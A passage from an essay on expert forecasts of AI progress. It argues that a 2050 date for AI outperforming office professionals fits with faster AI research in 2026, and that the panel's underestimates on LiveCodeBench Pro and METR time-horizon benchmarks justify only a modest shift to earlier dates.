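METR's slowdown can't explain much of that difference. A forecast that AI will master every office job around 2050 doesn't depend on assistants having been useful in 2025. The panel's milestone also covers far more than AI research. AI could double the pace of that research years before it outperformed lawyers, accountants and managers, so a 2050 date is compatible with an acceleration in 2026.

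The panel has a record of underestimating AI on benchmarks. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, the experts expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview before the survey ended.

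These errors are a reason to move the panel's dates somewhat earlier, but we can't tell from them how much earlier. The LiveCodeBench Pro score is just five correct answers out of fifteen. Both forecasts also concern programming tests, while the panel defines general intelligence in terms of outperforming professionals at their work.
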